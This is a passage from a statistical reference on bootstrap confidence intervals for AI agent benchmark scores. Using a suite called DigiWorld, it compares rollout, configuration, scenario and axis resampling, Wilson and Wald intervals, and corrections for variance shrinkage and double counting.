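The analyst can replace the average of the app rates at the end of step 5 with another summary without changing the resampling. D'Oro and colleagues mention a trimmed mean, a median and an interquartile mean. A 10% trimmed mean of 15 apps would usually drop the highest and lowest app rates and average the other 13. The analyst must redo the trimming in every replicate because the apps' order can change.

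A trimmed mean can protect against a faulty app. If a bug made every task impossible in an app where the agent would otherwise have succeeded 41% of the time, the plain mean of 15 apps would fall by 2.7 percentage points. The trimmed mean would probably exclude that app. For DigiWorld, the plain mean and the 10% trimmed mean were nearly identical, so D'Oro and colleagues kept the plain mean.

Success rates must lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much a single task can affect the average. In other fields, one task can dominate it. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied scores on Atari video games, where researchers set a human player's score to 1 and a program can score many times that on a single game. Researchers often reported the median across games for this reason, but a program could score zero on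 nearly half the games without changing the median. The median is also biased when there are few runs. For one algorithm, medians from 5 and from 100 runs differed by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over a competitor.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all games, discards the bottom and top quarters and averages the rest. Applied to single rollouts scored 0 or 1, it would turn a 41% success rate into a score of 32%, and any agent with a success rate below 25% would score zero. For a suite like DigiWorld, it makes sense only when applied to each app's success rate.

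The interval is for whichever summary the evaluator picks. A trimmed mean, for example, estimates performance on the middle-scoring apps, so it no longer counts every app equally.

### Where the method comes from

Statisticians resampled nested data long before the idea was applied to AI agents. Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979, and Davison and Hinkley's 1997 textbook, *Bootstrap Methods and their Application*, covers data with several stages of sampling. *The wild bootstrap for multilevel models* (2015) describes a two-stage version called the "cases bootstrap", which draws groups with replacement, then draws units with replacement within each drawn group. It needs weaker assumptions than the alternatives in that paper, which rely more on a fitted model, but its estimates are less precise when that model is right.

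The 2015 paper's advice on which layers to resample depends on the data. For repeated measurements of the same people, it advises resampling only the people, and for inhabitants of different countries, only the inhabitants. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021), which describes a software package, makes the same distinction with schools and students and offers a third version that resamples both. DigiWorld's apps correspond to the countries, so under the 2015 paper's advice they would stay fixed and only the data within them would be resampled.

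The more direct precedent in AI research is the 2021 work on Atari games by Agarwal and colleagues, to which the title of the DigiWorld paper is a homage. They examined a 26-game version of the benchmark, on which most published results came from only 3 or 5 training runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each and found that reported scores could be far from what more runs would give. They proposed the stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each game with replacement, keeping the number of runs the same, and then recomputes the score over all games. The games stay fixed, so the interval covers only the randomness of the runs.

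They also tested coverage, using one algorithm with 200 runs. They repeatedly picked a few of these runs, computed an interval and checked whether it contained the score from all 200. Percentile intervals worked well from about 10 runs per game but were too narrow with 3. The small-sample shrinkage that Hesterberg described explains at least part of the narrowness. With 3 runs per game, the bootstrap standard error of a mean is only 82% of its proper size, which by itself would reduce coverage from 95% to about 89%. With 10 runs, coverage would be about 94%.

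The software for this method, rliable, has an option that also resamples tasks. Google Research's example on the library's page uses 50,000 replicates. D'Oro and colleagues note that, without varied configurations, their procedure is analogous to applying rliable with task resampling switched on, separately within each app. They add the configuration layer and the fixed apps above it.

### Intervals for a single configuration

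D'Oro and colleagues use a different method for the agent's success rate on one configuration, where the data are just R rollouts with an observed rate p̂. The usual formula for this is the Wald interval,

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/R)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. It breaks down when all the outcomes are the same. After 0 successes in 3 attempts, p̂ is 0, the square root is 0, and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if three failures proved that the agent could never succeed.

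The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every true rate p for which the observed p̂ would be within z standard errors, using the standard error that goes with p and not the one estimated from p̂. Solving that condition for p gives

centre = (p̂ + z²/(2R)) / (1 + z²/R)

half-width = z/(1 + z²/R) × √(p̂(1−p̂)/R + z²/(4R²))

For 0 successes out of 3, z²/R is 1.28. The centre of the Wilson interval is 0.64/2.28 = 0.28 and the half-width is also 0.28, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.56. Three failures are therefore compatible with an agent that succeeds half the time, which is sensible given so little data. For 1 success out of 3, the Wilson interval runs from 0.06 to 0.79, whereas the Wald interval runs from −0.20 to 0.87 and includes impossible negative values.

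D'Oro and colleagues compared the Wald and Wilson intervals in a simulation based on about 19,500 DigiWorld configurations. With three rollouts, the Wald interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval contained it close to 95% of the time. The Wald interval did poorly mostly because it often had zero width. The simulation drew the true rate from a distribution with a mean of 12.5% for configurations with 0 successes in 3 attempts, and from the mirror-image distribution, with a mean of 87.5%, for those with 3 successes. By this reference's calculation, three new rollouts at such rates give a mixture of successes and failures only about 26% of the time. Otherwise, all three rollouts have the same outcome, so the Wald interval has zero width and misses the true rate.

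The exact figure depends on that choice of distribution, which gives the agent some chance of success on every task. If the true rate is exactly 0, a Wald interval from 0 to 0 is correct. Such cases may be common in DigiWorld, since about 68% of the observed configurations had no successes, about 32% had only successes, and almost none had mixed results. The Wald interval's real coverage could therefore be well above 25%. The defect is still serious, because an evaluator who sees three failures can't tell an impossible task from one that the agent completes a fifth of the time.

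The bootstrap computes the interval for the suite score from the raw 0s and 1s. It does not use the Wilson interval, although D'Oro and colleagues present the two together. An analyst also should not average the centres of the Wilson intervals to get a suite score. If the agent fails all three rollouts in 68% of configurations and succeeds in all three in the other 32%, the average centre is 0.42, although the agent's observed success rate is 0.32.

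The bootstrap shares some of the Wald interval's weakness. If an agent fails every rollout in an app, every resample of that app has a rate of 0, and the app adds nothing to the width of the suite interval. For data in which each person has written several texts, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding one imaginary person with one success and one failure before resampling, so that the results are never all alike. The equivalent in DigiWorld would be to add an imaginary scenario to each app, though this would pull the resampled scores slightly towards 50%.

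### One name for several procedures

That paper defines the hierarchical bootstrap as resampling people and then resampling each drawn person's texts, and the cluster bootstrap as resampling people and keeping all their texts. Sano and Itoga (2026), however, use the name "hierarchical bootstrap" differently in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)*, a study of agents that play Minecraft. They keep the 32 individual tasks fixed and resample only the episodes within each task, always drawing 50 per task. Agarwal and colleagues would call this a stratified bootstrap.

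Sano and Itoga report a success rate of 61.1% on individual tasks, plus or minus 1.9 points. Treating the 1,600 episodes as independent coin flips would give about 2.4 points, so their hierarchical bootstrap produces a narrower interval than the method it might seem to correct. The narrower interval is fine for a claim about the same 32 tasks, but a reader who knows the term "hierarchical bootstrap" from the DigiWorld paper would expect it to allow for other tasks as well.

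Other papers resample two layers, but not the same ones. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), on training agents by reinforcement learning, resamples its three training seeds with replacement, then the test items within each seed. It notes that coverage is only approximate with so few seeds. *GraSP* (2026), on agents that combine learned skills, resamples its three runs with replacement, then the task instances within each run.

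*GraSP* uses the same task instances in every run, so its tasks are not nested inside the runs. If the program draws tasks separately for each run, as the description suggests, an unusually easy or hard set of tasks in one run will tend to average out against the others. This could not happen in the experiment, because all three runs shared the same tasks. For a claim about new tasks, the bootstrap would therefore understate the standard error from the choice of tasks by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. DigiWorld's rollouts don't have this problem, because each belongs to one configuration of one scenario.

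Readers therefore learn very little from the name alone, and authors should list the layers. One sentence is enough for the version described here: "We kept the 15 apps fixed, resampled scenarios, configurations and rollouts in that order, and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of 10,000 suite scores."

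## What does each cumulative variant count, and what does it miss?

The hierarchical bootstrap for DigiWorld resamples scenarios, configurations and rollouts, but an analyst can resample fewer layers. The first cumulative variant resamples only rollouts, and each later variant adds the next higher layer. Under the additive model, we can calculate the variance that each variant gives on average and compare it with the true variance of the suite score, σ_s²/(AS) + σ_c²/(ASC) + σ_r²/(ASCR).

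The comparison concerns systematic error, which *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) separates from the random error that comes from using a limited number of replicates.

The algebra below assumes a balanced suite and a bootstrap that draws whole configurations. D'Oro and colleagues instead resample each axis separately, which changes the configuration term, as covered in the next section. The worked numbers are this reference's own calculations unless a source is named.

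### Shrinkage in a single layer

Suppose a layer has n members whose values are drawn from a distribution with variance σ². If the analyst draws n of the recorded values with replacement, the average of the draws has variance v/n, where v is the average squared deviation of the recorded values from their own mean. The expected value of v is (1 − 1/n)σ², which is smaller than σ² because the recorded mean shifts with the recorded values.

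This is the small-sample shrinkage that Hesterberg described, stated for the variance instead of the standard error. For example, if the agent completes a configuration half the time, the true rollout variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With three rollouts, all three have the same outcome a quarter of the time, and v is 0. Otherwise the observed rate is 1/3 or 2/3, and v is 2/9. So v averages 3/4 × 2/9 = 1/6, which is 0.25 multiplied by the factor 1 − 1/3.

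DigiWorld's simulated suite has 9,720 rollouts, but they come in groups of three, so the bootstrap underestimates the rollout variance by a third. Its 120 scenarios come in groups of eight, one group per app, so the bootstrap underestimates the scenario variance by an eighth.

### Adding one layer at a time

**Rollouts only.** Every scenario and configuration stays in place, and the analyst redraws the R rollouts of each configuration. The expected rollout variance within a configuration is (1 − 1/R)σ_r², and the suite score averages over ASCR rollouts, so the expected bootstrap variance is

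(1 − 1/R) × σ_r² / (ASCR)

This variant leaves out variance from scenarios and configurations. With one rollout per configuration, its variance estimate is zero, because the only possible redraw is the original outcome.

**Adding configurations.** The analyst now draws configurations within each scenario before drawing rollouts. The variance from the rollout draws stays the same, and the configuration draws add their own. Their contribution depends on how much the *observed* success rates of a scenario's configurations differ. Each observed rate is an average of only R rollouts, so these rates differ by σ_c² for real reasons and by another σ_r²/R through luck. The added variance is

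(1 − 1/C) × (σ_c² + σ_r²/R) / (ASC)

**Adding scenarios.** The same reasoning applies one layer up. An observed scenario rate contains the scenario effect, the average of C configuration effects and the average of CR pieces of rollout noise. Drawing scenarios adds

(1 − 1/S) × (σ_s² + σ_c²/C + σ_r²/(CR)) / (AS)

**Adding apps.** If the analyst also draws the apps, this adds (1 − 1/A)/A times the variance among the observed app rates. The variance among those rates includes the real differences between apps, σ_a², and the variance from the lower levels, σ_s²/S + σ_c²/(SC) + σ_r²/(SCR).

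The contributions add up because the lower-level draws are centred on the observed data. Over many replicates, each scenario's resampled rates average to its observed rate.

Each entry in the next table is the factor by which a variant multiplies the corresponding part of the true variance, so the ideal is 1 for every random layer and 0 for a fixed one.

| Layers resampled | σ_a²/A | σ_s²/(AS) | σ_c²/(ASC) | σ_r²/(ASCR) |
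|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1/R |
| Rollouts, configurations | 0 | 0 | 1 − 1/C | 2 − 1/C − 1/R |
| Rollouts, configurations, scenarios | 0 | 1 − 1/S | 2 − 1/S − 1/C | 3 − 1/S − 1/C − 1/R |
| All four, including apps | 1 − 1/A | 2 − 1/A − 1/S | 3 − 1/A − 1/S − 1/C | 4 − 1/A − 1/S − 1/C − 1/R |
| *True variance, apps fixed* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *True variance, apps random* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

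Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, make the same kind of comparison for data with crossed rather than nested layers, such as films and the people who rate them. They call the multipliers in the bootstrap variance "gain coefficients".

The fractions in the table come from shrinkage. The whole numbers come from a separate problem, which is that the bootstrap counts some variances more than once. Even if every layer were so large that shrinkage disappeared, the bootstrap of scenarios, configurations and rollouts would count the scenario variance once, the configuration variance twice and the rollout variance three times.

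### The variants with DigiWorld's numbers

The next table uses the simulated suite's sizes (A = 15, S = 8, C = 27 and R = 3) and the variance components from the first section (0.0625 for scenarios, 0.0025 for configurations and 0.16 for rollouts).

| Layers resampled | Scenario multiplier | Configuration multiplier | Rollout multiplier | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
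| Rollouts, configurations | 0 | 0.96 | 1.63 | 0.53 |
| Rollouts, configurations, scenarios | 0.88 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 2.23 |
| *True value, apps fixed* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.32 |

Resampling only the rollouts gives a standard error of 0.33 points, which is about a seventh of the true one if the claim is about new scenarios. For the same-suite target, where the scenarios and configurations are fixed, the true standard error is 0.41 points, and the estimate is too small only because of shrinkage.

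Adding configurations raises the standard error to 0.53 points, mostly because this step counts rollout noise a second time. The observed rates of a scenario's configurations have an expected variance of 0.0025 + 0.16/3 = 0.056, of which about 96% is rollout noise and the rest comes from varied themes and data profiles. The interval still leaves out the differences between scenarios, which make up 97% of the true variance.

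Adding the scenarios produces the large jump. The full hierarchy reaches 2.23 points, 4% below the true value. Its scenario term is an eighth too small and its rollout term is two and a half times too large, but the two errors partly cancel.

These figures depend on how the noise is split between rollouts and configurations, and the split is doubtful. A rollout variance of 0.16 implies that about 48% of configurations would have mixed results in three attempts, but the DigiWorld evaluations had almost none. In the extreme case where rollouts of the same configuration always agree and all the noise within a scenario comes from configurations, the variant with only rollouts has a standard error of exactly 0. Adding configurations raises it to 0.69 points, and the full hierarchy gives 2.34, against a true value of 2.39. The lower variants change substantially, but the full hierarchy stays close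 to the true value because the scenario term still dominates.

Resampling the apps as well gives a standard error of 4.53 points, if the app means have a standard deviation of 0.13 as assumed earlier. This should be compared with the true standard error for the new-app target, 4.08 points, so the interval is 11% too wide. Most of the excess comes from counting scenario variation twice. Each app's rate is based on only eight scenarios, so the differences between apps partly reflect how hard those eight are, and resampling scenarios already includes that variation. METR's bootstrap of task families, tasks and attempts presumably counts some variation twice in the same way, although its time horizon is not an average, so these multipliers don't apply to it exactly.

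### Why the bootstrap counts noise more than once

Resampling every layer follows Hesterberg's advice to imitate how the data arose. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* gives similar advice, using the example of drawing hospitals, then patients within hospitals, then measurements within patients.

The imitation is imperfect, however, because the analyst doesn't know the scenarios' true success rates. Suppose two scenarios are equally difficult, and the agent succeeds in 30 of 81 attempts at one and 36 of 81 at the other. Their true rates are the same, so in the real process luck affects the results only once, when the agent makes its attempts. In the bootstrap, luck affects the results twice, when the analyst draws between scenarios whose rates appear to differ and again when the analyst redraws the attempts.

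The same problem affects measurements of fairness. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) studied how much a model's accuracy differs between demographic groups. The variance among the groups' observed accuracies equals, on average, the true variance plus the groups' average sampling variance. A model that is equally accurate for every group therefore appears uneven, especially when some groups are small. Bootstrapping the people within each group adds more sampling noise, so Lum and colleagues had to correct for both the noise in the original data and the noise the bootstrap added. In their example with income data, some differences between groups that had seemed statistically significant no longer were after the correction.

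The algorithm described earlier requires fresh lower-level draws for each copy of a scenario, and a program that reuses them can make the repetition worse. Brennan (2006), in *Unbiased Estimates of Variance Components with Bootstrap Procedures*, gives a way to see why by counting matches. When four items are drawn with replacement from a set of four, there are 12 ordered pairs of different draws, and each pair has a one-in-four chance of being the same item, so on average three pairs match. Each draw also matches itself, which makes seven matches, where four distinct items would have four. If matching draws share the same noise, that noise does not average out between them, and its variance is 7/4 times what it would be with independent noise.

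In general the factor is 2 − 1/n. For DigiWorld's eight scenarios per app it is 1.875 and would apply to all the variance from the configuration and rollout draws. The standard error of the full hierarchy would rise from 2.23 to 2.29 points. This is closer to the true 2.32, but only because another error cancels more of the shrinkage.

### Resampling only the scenarios

The cluster bootstrap avoids the repetition by drawing whole scenarios within each app and leaving their contents unchanged. Only the scenario step of the earlier derivation remains, so the expected variance is

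(1 − 1/S) × (σ_s² + σ_c²/C + σ_r²/(CR)) / (AS)

The second bracket divided by AS is the true variance of the suite score. The cluster bootstrap therefore multiplies every component by the same factor, 1 − 1/S. It accounts for the agent's luck without redrawing rollouts because the observed scenario rates already include that luck.

For every balanced data set, the hierarchical bootstrap's variance exactly equals the cluster bootstrap's variance plus the variance from resampling only configurations and rollouts. In the previous section's toy suite of five scenarios, resampling only the scenarios gives a variance of 0.0229, and resampling only configurations and rollouts gives 0.0095. Their sum is 0.0324, and its square root is the standard deviation of 0.18 found in that section.

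In *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000), McCullagh derived the exact bootstrap variances for data with two nested layers, blocks and observations. He found that resampling only the blocks gave the best estimate of the overall mean's variance, off only by the factor (b − 1)/b for b blocks. Resampling only within blocks gave a misleadingly small estimate. He wrote that resampling both layers gives variances that are "too large in finite samples" and is "certainly inferior" to resampling blocks alone.

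In McCullagh's formulas, however, resampling both layers overstates the variance only if the repeated counting outweighs the shrinkage. It usually does when there are many blocks, because the shrinkage is then tiny. But with eight scenarios per app and large differences between them, it doesn't, and the full hierarchy gives intervals that are slightly too narrow. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* also simplifies this point.

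The 2018 paper cites McCullagh as showing that a second round of resampling within blocks is "conservative and unnecessary". The second round is unnecessary for a mean, but it is conservative only relative to the cluster bootstrap, and not always relative to the true uncertainty. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* more carefully describes the hierarchical bootstrap as more conservative than the cluster version.

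The ranking also depends on the statistic. McCullagh also considered the difference between two treatments applied within every block. For that difference, resampling both layers with fresh draws gave a variance that was wrong only by the factor (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of observations per block, whereas reusing the inner draws for repeated blocks nearly doubled the variance. A bootstrap that works well for the suite score may therefore work poorly for, say, the difference between light and dark themes.

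Statisticians have long resampled only the top layer of nested data. Owen and Eckles describe this as common practice. Robinson (2013) reported on an R mailing list, in *bootstrapping respecting subject level information*, that Davison and Hinkley's textbook recommends sampling subjects but not within subjects.

The argument for accepting a method that errs on the wide side is weaker for a balanced nested suite than for crossed data, because a simple correction to the cluster bootstrap gives an unbiased variance for the nested suite. McCullagh had proved that no resampling method of a very broad class does this for crossed data, which is the kind Owen and Eckles were working with. They show that, for a data set of 100 million film ratings, a bootstrap that ignores the structure can understate the contribution of differences between films by a factor of about 56,000. Their own method overstates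 the variance by a factor of three at most, which they consider far more acceptable.

### Correcting the shrinkage

The cluster bootstrap multiplies the whole variance by (S − 1)/S, so the analyst can correct this by multiplying the bootstrap variance by S/(S − 1). With eight scenarios per app, the correction factor is 8/7, which raises the standard error from 2.17 points to the true value of 2.32.

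For a percentile interval, the equivalent is to multiply each resampled score's distance from the observed score by √(S/(S − 1)). Cheng and colleagues do this in their tests of language models on soil questions. Their bootstrap redraws 20 repeated answers per item in one task and 10 per item and presentation order in another, so they multiply the distances by √(20/19) and √(10/9), which increases them by about 2.6% and 5.4%. For three rollouts, the increase would be 22%. Alternatively, drawing S − 1 scenarios per app instead of S raises the bootstrap variance by exactly the required amount.

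DigiWorld's apps have different numbers of scenarios, so each app needs its own factor. In each replicate, the analyst would scale up each app's deviation from its observed rate by that app's factor, then average across apps.

For the plain mean, no resampling is necessary. If every scenario in an app has the same number of rollouts, the corrected variance is

(s_1²/S_1 + s_2²/S_2 + … + s_A²/S_A) / A²

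where s_a² is the ordinary sample variance of the scenario rates in app a, with S_a − 1 in the denominator. Formulas of this kind exist for deeper hierarchies too. Kalibera and Jones (2020), in *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals*, develop one for the running times of computer programs, with any number of layers, and offer a hierarchical bootstrap as an alternative. The bootstrap remains useful for a trimmed mean or another statistic that has no simple formula.

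The 8/7 variance correction is meant for the cluster bootstrap. Applying it to the full hierarchy would raise the standard error from 2.23 to 2.39 points, which is 3% too large, because it removes the scenario shrinkage but not the repeated counting.

A correction factor borrowed from another design can also bias the estimate. Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, studied experiments in which several laboratories repeat the same measurement. They estimated the variances within and between laboratories, rather than the mean, using correction factors adapted from a crossed design. With five laboratories and five measurements in each, the corrected two-stage bootstrap overestimated the variance within laboratories by roughly 25%. The algebra above suggests a reason. Redrawing whole laboratories does not shrink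 the variance within them, so the borrowed formula's factor of 5/4 for the number of laboratories would inflate the estimate by 25%.

### When the full hierarchy is too wide

Shrinkage makes the full hierarchy's interval too narrow and repeated counting makes it too wide, so the net effect depends on how much the scenarios differ. The next table varies σ_s and keeps the other DigiWorld inputs the same. Standard errors are in percentage points.

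| σ_s | True value | Full hierarchy | Cluster bootstrap | Error of full hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.39 | +57% |
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.58 | +26% |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.94 | +7% |
| 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.51 | 1.42 | about 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.32 | 2.23 | 2.17 | −4% |

The cluster bootstrap's interval is 6% too narrow in every row, and the correction would remove that error. The full hierarchy's interval has the correct width when the variance from redrawing configurations and rollouts equals 1/S of the true variance, which in this example happens at a σ_s of about 0.16. As σ_s increases further, the interval becomes too narrow, and the error approaches the cluster bootstrap's 6%. The full hierarchy's interval can never be narrower than the cluster bootstrap's.

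An analyst can gauge this problem by computing both intervals. If their widths are nearly equal, lower-layer noise matters little and either interval will do. If the hierarchical interval is much wider, much of its width comes from counting the same noise more than once.

D'Oro and colleagues report a simulation of the extreme case where scenarios and configurations don't differ at all, with ten scenarios per app, 27 configurations and three rollouts. Resampling only the rollouts gave intervals 1.3 points wide. Undoing the shrinkage implies a correct width of about 1.6 points. Resampling scenarios and rollouts gave 2.4 points, and resampling the full hierarchy gave 6.1. These last two kinds of interval contained the true score in every simulated experiment, a sign that they are too wide for a nominal level of 95%.

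The formulas predict the direction of these results but not their full size. For scenarios and rollouts, they give about 2.0 points with fresh draws and 2.3 if repeated scenarios share their rollout draws, so the simulation may have reused draws. For the full hierarchy, they give about 2.5 points if whole configurations are resampled with fresh draws. The reported interval was much wider, partly because the axes were resampled separately.

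The published DigiWorld evaluation is much less extreme. If each of its 387 scenarios has 20 configurations with one rollout each, and the variance components are the same as above, the true standard error is 1.45 points with the real number of scenarios in each app. The full hierarchy with whole configurations gives 1.49, and the cluster bootstrap gives 1.41. Both are off by about 0.04 points, which is less than the chance variation in the estimate. In the simulated suite, where 120 scenarios in 15 groups leave 105 independent pieces of information about their spread, a standard error estimated from one experiment would typically be off by about 7% if the scenario rates followed a bell curve.

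## What changes when configurations combine several axes?

The calculations so far have treated each configuration as a separate unit inside its scenario. But a DigiWorld configuration combines one value from each of four axes, and the same values recur across configurations. The dark theme, for example, appears with many data profiles, each of which appears with many themes.

Two factors are nested if each unit of the lower one belongs to a single unit of the higher one, as each rollout belongs to one configuration. They are crossed if any value of one can occur with any value of the other, as themes and data profiles can. Crossing matters because configurations with the same theme are not independent. If the agent often misreads dark screens, it will tend to fail in every configuration with a dark theme.

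When configurations combine several axes, D'Oro and colleagues resample each axis separately within a scenario instead of drawing whole configurations. This captures real differences between themes or profiles much better, but it counts random noise several times. Worked numbers below are this reference's own calculations unless a source is named.

### Axis resampling on a 3×3 grid

Take one scenario with three themes and three data profiles, and one rollout for each of the nine configurations.

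| Outcome | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light theme | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark theme | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| High-contrast theme | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The observed success rate is 4/9, or 0.44. The analyst draws three themes with replacement and gets light, light and dark, then draws three profiles and gets 1, 3 and 3. The replicate consists of every drawn theme paired with every drawn profile. The analyst drew the light theme twice and profile 3 twice, so that configuration appears 2 × 2 = 4 times. Each configuration's weight is the product of its axis weights:

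| Weight | Profile 1 (drawn once) | Profile 2 (not drawn) | Profile 3 (drawn twice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (drawn twice) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Dark (drawn once) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| High contrast (not drawn) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to nine, so the resampled success rate is (2 + 4)/9 = 0.67. A single rollout, for the light theme with profile 3, carries almost half of the weight in this replicate, even though its outcome may be due to luck.

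Such concentration is typical. With three axes of three values each, as in the DigiWorld simulation, an average replicate contains only about 9 of the 27 configurations. Drawing 27 whole configurations with replacement would give about 17 distinct ones.

### How many times the noise counts

Suppose the axes have no effect, so the observed success rates of a scenario's n configurations differ only by chance. Each rate contains independent noise with variance σ², so the true variance of the scenario's average is σ²/n.

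A replicate multiplies each configuration's noise by that configuration's weight. The noise terms are independent of one another, so the expected bootstrap variance is σ²/n times an inflation factor equal to the variance of a single configuration's weight.

To find it, start with one axis that has L values. The analyst makes L draws, and each has a 1/L chance of picking a given value, so the number of times that value comes up has mean 1 and variance 1 − 1/L. Its mean square is the variance plus the squared mean, or 2 − 1/L. With d axes, the draws are independent, so the mean square of the product is (2 − 1/L) multiplied by itself d times. The mean of the product is still 1. Subtracting its square gives

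inflation = (2 − 1/L)^d − 1

For a single axis with L values, this is 1 − 1/L, the usual small-sample shrinkage. For three axes with three values each, it is (5/3)³ − 1 = 3.63, and it approaches 7 as the number of values per axis grows. For four axes with ten values each, roughly DigiWorld's full range, it is 12.0.

The same reasoning applies to real effects. An axis has a main effect if one of its values, such as the dark theme, helps or hurts regardless of the other axes. An interaction depends on a combination of values, such as a dark theme that causes trouble only with long contact lists. In a complete grid, an effect involving k axes has a multiplier of (2 − 1/L)^k − 1, because the other axes average out. The next table compares the two ways of resampling 27 configurations before rollouts are redrawn, and the ideal value in every row is 1.

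| Source of variance | Drawing whole configurations | Drawing each axis |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of one axis | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Interaction of two axes | 0.30 | 1.78 |
| Interaction of all three, and rollout noise | 0.96 | 3.63 |

Drawing whole configurations misses 93% of the variance from a main effect, because it treats 27 configurations as 27 separate pieces of evidence about themes when there are only three themes. Axis resampling addresses this problem, but whether the benefit outweighs its drawbacks depends on how large the main effects are compared with the noise.

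### No resampling scheme is exact

McCullagh proved that no resampling scheme in a broad class is exact for crossed data. The proof concerns the average of a complete grid of rows and columns, such as themes and profiles.

Noise affects the differences between row averages and also those between column averages. An estimate that adds up the two kinds of variation therefore includes the noise twice, and has to subtract it once. McCullagh showed that only one unbiased estimate treats all rows alike and all columns alike, and it contains this subtraction:

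(row mean square + column mean square − residual mean square) / number of cells

The row and column mean squares measure variation between row averages and between column averages, and the residual mean square measures the remaining variation. The estimate can be negative because the residual mean square is subtracted. For example, in a 2×2 grid, the agent might succeed with the light theme on profile 1 and the dark theme on profile 2, and fail on the other two configurations. Every row and column then averages 0.5, so the row and column mean squares are zero. The residual mean square is 1, and the estimated variance is −0.25.

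A bootstrap variance is never negative because it is the variance of resampled scores. If the analyst chooses the draws without looking at the outcomes, it is also a quadratic function of the data, like the estimate above. McCullagh showed that no nonnegative quadratic function converges to the right variance in every case as the grid grows, so no bootstrap that chooses its draws this way can do so either.

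The proof does not rule out schemes that adapt to the data. *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (Menzel, 2017) presents one that combines ordinary resampling with random multipliers. It works for any fixed data-generating process as the grid grows. But Menzel proved that no procedure can estimate the distribution of the average uniformly well across all such processes. The difficult cases arise when the main effects nearly vanish but an interaction remains, for example if every theme helps with some profiles and hurts equally with others. The average of such a grid may not follow a bell curve, even when the grid is large.

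These results describe large grids, but DigiWorld has only about ten themes per app. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) notes that the standard theory requires the numbers of rows and columns to grow without bound. The paper offers a permutation test that avoids this requirement, but the test is designed for regression models, not an average score.

### When the extra width is harmless

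Owen's *The pigeonhole bootstrap* studied separate resampling of rows and columns for data with many gaps, such as film ratings, where most customers have rated few films. In his model, each observation is the sum of an overall mean, a row effect with variance σ_A², a column effect with variance σ_B² and a remainder with variance σ_E². The true variance of the average of N observations is

(ν_A σ_A² + ν_B σ_B² + σ_E²) / N

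Here ν_A is the number of observations that share a row with a typical observation, counting the observation itself, and ν_B is the same for columns. In a complete 3×3 grid, both are 3. For the Netflix ratings Owen analysed, ν is about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films. Resampling rows and columns separately gives, on average, a variance of about

((ν_A + 2)σ_A² + (ν_B + 2)σ_B² + 3σ_E²) / N

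The 3 is the two-axis case of the inflation formula for many values. The added 2s come from gaps in the grid and disappear when the grid is complete.

None of this matters much when ν is in the hundreds. Even if films made no difference and customers varied only as much as the remainder, the estimated Netflix variance would be 0.6% too high. Owen and Eckles extended the analysis to r crossed factors and found that the highest-order interaction is inflated by a factor of about 2^r − 1, which is 7 for three factors. They consider this acceptable because main effects usually dominate the variance of an average over a large data set, and the method inflates those very little.

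In DigiWorld's simulated grid, by contrast, each theme appears in only nine of a scenario's 27 configurations, so ν is 9. As calculated earlier, about 96% of the variance between the configurations' observed rates is rollout noise. Even if all the rest were the main effect of a single axis, resampling the axes would make the estimate of within-scenario variance 2.8 times too large. Owen and Eckles warn that their approximations may not hold when a factor has few values.

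### What axis resampling does to the DigiWorld intervals

In the suite score, differences between scenarios mask most of this inflation. With the variance components used earlier and fresh draws throughout, the standard error is 0.86 points when resampling axes and rollouts, compared with 0.53 when resampling whole configurations and rollouts. Most of the increase is repeated noise, which also contributes to the 56% coverage that D'Oro and colleagues report for this variant.

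Adding scenarios brings the standard error to 2.33 points, almost exactly the true 2.32. The match is partly luck, because the repeated noise offsets the shrinkage in the scenario variance.

The inflation is clearer in the simulation with identical scenarios, where differences between scenarios can't obscure it. The next table compares the interval widths that D'Oro and colleagues report with predictions for fresh and for shared lower-level draws. With shared draws, scenarios and rollouts behave like two more crossed axes, and the inflation is the product of (2 − 1/L) over the resampled layers, minus 1, where L is the number of items in each layer. For ten scenarios, three axes of three values and three rollouts, that is 1.9 × 4.63 × 1.67 − 1 = 13.7.

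| Layers resampled | Reported width (points) | Predicted, fresh draws | Predicted, shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, rollouts | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Scenarios, axes | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Scenarios, axes, rollouts | 6.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The correct width is about 1.6 points. Shared draws match all three reported widths to within rounding of the inputs, while fresh draws match none. This strengthens the earlier evidence that the simulation's code reused its draws, for example by picking one list of rollout numbers and applying it to every configuration. If the code also did this in the simulation with realistic scenario differences, the full hierarchy's standard error there would be about 2.61 points, which is 13% too large.

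### Configurations sampled at random do not fill a grid

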